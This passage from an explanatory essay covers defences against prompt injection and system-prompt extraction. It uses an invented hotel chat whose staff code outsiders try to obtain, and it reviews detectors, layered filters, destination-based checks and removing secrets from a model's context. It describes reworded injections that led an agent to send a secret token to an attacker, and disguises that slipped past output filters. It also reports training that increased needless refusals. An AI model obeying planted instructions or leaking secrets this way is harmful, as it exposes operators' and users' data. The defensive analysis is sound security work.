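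Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, most of a detector's alarms could be false, because most people in a public chat aren't attackers. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 1,000 people who open the hotel's chat are outsiders trying to get the staff code. If the detector judged each person once and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the other 980, it would raise about 33 false alarms, compared with at most 20 correct ones. AdvGuard also blocks the rest of the session when it flags a cluster, so an innocent guest could lose the whole conversation.

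The paper's combined accuracy scores understate the share of alarms that are false. Nayan and colleagues describe a ratio of nine harmless messages to every attack. At that ratio, a 3.4% false-alarm rate would make about 23% of all alarms false, but the combined score they report for that test implies less than 4%. The separate rates for detected attacks and false alarms are safer to rely on.

AdvGuard would probably do little against the training-guide request. It starts analysing clusters only after 30 related messages, and the requester may need only one or three. Until then, only the first stage can catch the request. That stage caught at least 95% of attacks in one experiment and 69% in another, but it looks for attempts to obtain a system prompt, and a request for a page about the front desk doesn't mention one. The requester can also restart the message count by opening a new chat,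 since the detector keeps a separate history for each session. None of the tests measured how often the detector would block a real training manager. Their harmless messages were mostly maths problems, reading questions and everyday conversation.

OpenAI says AI firewalls, as products that classify incoming text as an attack or ordinary input are sometimes called, usually miss fully developed social engineering. It compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie. No such product could tell a trainer's message from an identical one sent by a stranger.

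A detector can still enforce a rule that doesn't depend on who is asking. If the hotel wants nobody to get the code through the public chat, it can block every request whose complete answer would include the code. The detector then doesn't need to check whether the request is truthful, but it blocks the trainer as well as the stranger, and the hotel has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Several checks in a row

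Operators can combine defences so that an attack has to get past all of them. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested three defences on assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. A filter compared each document with known attacks and with harmless text. A restructured prompt marked where each document began and ended, and told the model to treat it as reference material. A final check examined the reply for signs of an attack, such as leaked system information.

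| Defences in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless documents flagged | Task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Document filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and restructured prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, restructured prompt and reply check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The figures cover 847 attack cases on seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which newer models have since replaced. The attacker could plant text in documents but couldn't type into the chat. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to get around the defences after learning how they worked.

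If each attempt had an independent 8.7% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The false alarms are also a problem for the hotel, because most of them came from legitimate documents that contained instruction-like language, such as technical manuals, and a genuine guide for front-desk staff consists largely of instructions.

Adding more layers of defence doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues tried several additions, including repeating the operator's rule after the user's message and having a second model rewrite the reply. Most of these made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. On the version they had already trained, the additions improved robustness less and reduced general ability more, and some lowered both. An operator who copies a layered design from a study of old models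 might therefore add checks that a newer model doesn't need.

### Checks on wording and checks on destination

All of these layers check what a text says. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared such checks with ones based only on where information is being sent. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a fake secret token, which it was allowed to send to only one trusted address. The attacker controlled the page and wanted the token sent elsewhere.

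GPT-4o resisted all ten plainly worded kinds of attack. The researchers then reworded one of them in seven ways, so that the same transfer looked like a routine technical requirement and the output would look incomplete without the token. Two of the rewordings worked in every trial, and two others never worked. The reworded attacks resemble the sample guide entry, which also looks unfinished without the code, but their instructions came from a page rather than from the user.

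Removing the agent's secrecy rule raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 32% to 38%. Rahman and Kim conclude that the attacks didn't persuade the model to break the rule. The model treated the transfer as part of its task and apparently never applied the rule to it, much as some of Hofling's nurses never noticed the maximum dose on the label.

A better-written rule helped, but not reliably. None of 120 attacks succeeded when the rule listed the ways the token might leak and forbade sending it "in any form". When the rule kept the list but dropped that catch-all phrase, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded.

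Filters on outgoing text had a similar weakness. One blocked any message that contained the exact token, so the attacker had the model disguise it. An improved filter decoded the disguises its designers had thought of and stopped all of those, but it never caught one that they had left out. Exact matching also misses disguised leaks in extraction tests, and a hotel that searched replies for the staff code would miss the same leaks.

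The researchers compared five setups on one agent built with Llama 3.1 8B. SecAlign, a published method, trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

| Arrangement | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No special defence | 21.2% |
| Page text in a separate, untrusted channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Only approved destinations allowed | 0% |
| One model plans, another reads the page | 0% |

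Each of the first three figures comes from a single run, and repeating the same test with GPT-4o had shifted its results by about eight percentage points, so these figures don't show that separating the text made things worse. SecAlign stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, so it was working as designed, but it didn't protect against these attacks.

The two zeros follow from the designs, and Rahman and Kim say such results aren't discoveries. Software that refuses to send anything to an unapproved address will block the token however the attacker words the page. The last arrangement uses separate models to read the page and hold the token, so neither has access to both. The drawbacks are more informative. A list of approved addresses also blocks legitimate messages to any other address, and the two-model arrangement failed to produce a good summary for one of ten harmless pages. It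 would do worse on tasks where the plan has to change with what the page says.

In one part of the study, wording-based detection flagged all 80 attack pages and no clean ones. The detector was a separate copy of GPT-4o mini, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's comparison with lying, because the detector didn't have to decide whether anything on the page was true. A web page has no good reason to tell a visitor's assistant to transmit a secret, so the instruction itself was enough to identify an attack. The wording of the training-guide request isn't enough to identify it as an attack, because real trainers write guides too.

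Rahman and Kim also showed ChatGPT's public version some of the pages that had worked on GPT-4o, and it didn't reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. They couldn't tell whether a different model, a filter or something else in the product was responsible.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security, to decide where such limits belong. An attack needs both a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. If an agent reads email from strangers and can open web addresses, the email is a source and the ability to open addresses is a sink, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The operator looks for paths from sources to sinks and puts a check on each path.

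OpenAI's Safe Url check in ChatGPT blocks transfers of information to third parties or asks the user to confirm them. After blocking a transfer, it tells the agent to find another way to do the task. It also covers pages that the agent opens in the Atlas browser and searches made during Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs operate in a closed environment that asks for consent before any unexpected communication.

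In the hotel case, the request enters through the chat box (the source) and the code leaves in the assistant's reply (the sink), so neither Safe Url nor a list of approved addresses would keep the code from the requester. The nearest equivalent is to check who is receiving the reply, which requires a login.

### Taking the code out of the model's context

The surest way to protect the hotel's staff code is to delete it from the system prompt. A model computes its reply from its context and what it learned in training, so if the code is in neither, the reply can't contain information about it. Any six-digit code the assistant gave would be a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. This holds whatever identity, purpose or document the requester invents, and it doesn't depend on the model's training. It fails only if the code enters the context another way, such as through a tool's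 error message or a retrieved staff note.

The assistant still has to help employees whose bookings fail, but it doesn't need to know the discount code if a separate service can apply the discount. The employee signs in on a staff page and asks the assistant to apply the staff rate to a booking. The assistant passes the booking number to the service, which looks up the signed-in account, checks that it belongs to a current employee, and applies the rate. The service reports back only whether it applied the rate or refused.

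The service has to take the employee's identity from the login, never from the assistant's message. Otherwise a stranger could get the assistant to request the discount and receive it without learning the code. The service also shouldn't reveal whether a guessed code is correct, or a stranger could use the assistant to test guesses.

A service that grants discounts one booking at a time can cap them, at four a year for each employee for example, which a code can't do. A stolen password then costs the hotel only a few discounts. In the earlier invented figures, a login gave odds of 25 to 1. At those odds, saving an employee a $10 phone call is worth the risk if a mistake costs less than $250.

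Customer records need a different arrangement, because the assistant has to read them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give an assistant access only to what it needs and what the user is allowed to see. The application signs the guest in and sends the account number to the database, which returns only that guest's bookings. If the guest then claims to be someone else, the assistant can't disclose that person's bookings because it doesn't have them. This restriction would have prevented disclosure in the false-identity test by Fazlija and colleagues.

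The centre also recommends masking sensitive fields before a model receives them. The hotel's assistant could then help a real trainer by writing the guide entry with a placeholder for the staff code. The hotel's document system would fill in the real code only when a manager with permission opens the page, so the model would never handle it.

These limits don't prevent every leak. An employee with access to everything can still receive or forward too much, as the office agents did in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Requiring a login also gives outsiders a reason to steal a password or persuade a help desk to reset one, as Clorox alleges a caller did. The centre therefore advises keeping records of who asked, what the assistant read and what it returned, and protecting those records so that they don't leak too.

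### What refusals cost

Any defence that screens requests will sometimes refuse someone entitled to an answer. For the hotel's code, these refusals cost little. In the invented figures, five of every 1,000 people in the chat are employees who need the code, and refusing one costs a $10 phone call. Refusing all of them over 10,000 chats costs $500, the same as one leak. Those chats also include 200 outsiders who want the code, so refusing everyone saves money if it prevents more than one leak to them. Refusals would cost more for information that staff need often or urgently.

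Developers who test only resistance to attack may choose a model that is less helpful and refuses more harmless requests. Guo and colleagues trained another version of GPT-5 Mini without the examples of harmless requests that look forbidden. It was slightly more robust than the version trained with them, at 95.7% compared with 94.1%. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

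Even the better version scored lower on two measures after training. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on everyday work questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, but OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the company's summary of the same work, lists both figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

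Operators can avoid some of these drawbacks by having less to protect. A leaked system prompt helps later attacks, and Wallace and colleagues mention that it may also contain valuable business logic, which a competitor could copy. But *Just Ask* and the Bing Chat case suggest that operators shouldn't count on a prompt staying hidden, so secrecy may only delay these harms.

Guarding the prompt also has drawbacks. The assistant has to refuse questions about how it works, or deflect them with answers as misleading as the one in the 2024 training data, and a detector will inevitably interrupt some innocent guests. xAI publishes the instructions for Grok. If an operator does the same, nobody has a reason to extract them, and customers can see whether the operator has told the assistant to steer them towards more expensive rooms.

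Publishing a prompt doesn't protect codes or records, which have to stay out of it. But an operator that knows outsiders will read its prompt is less likely to leave a password in it. Cryptographers follow a similar principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883: a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Once the hotel's staff code has moved to its own service, the prompt contains only check-in times, the rules on pets and a description of the booking tool, and the hotel could print most of that on its website.
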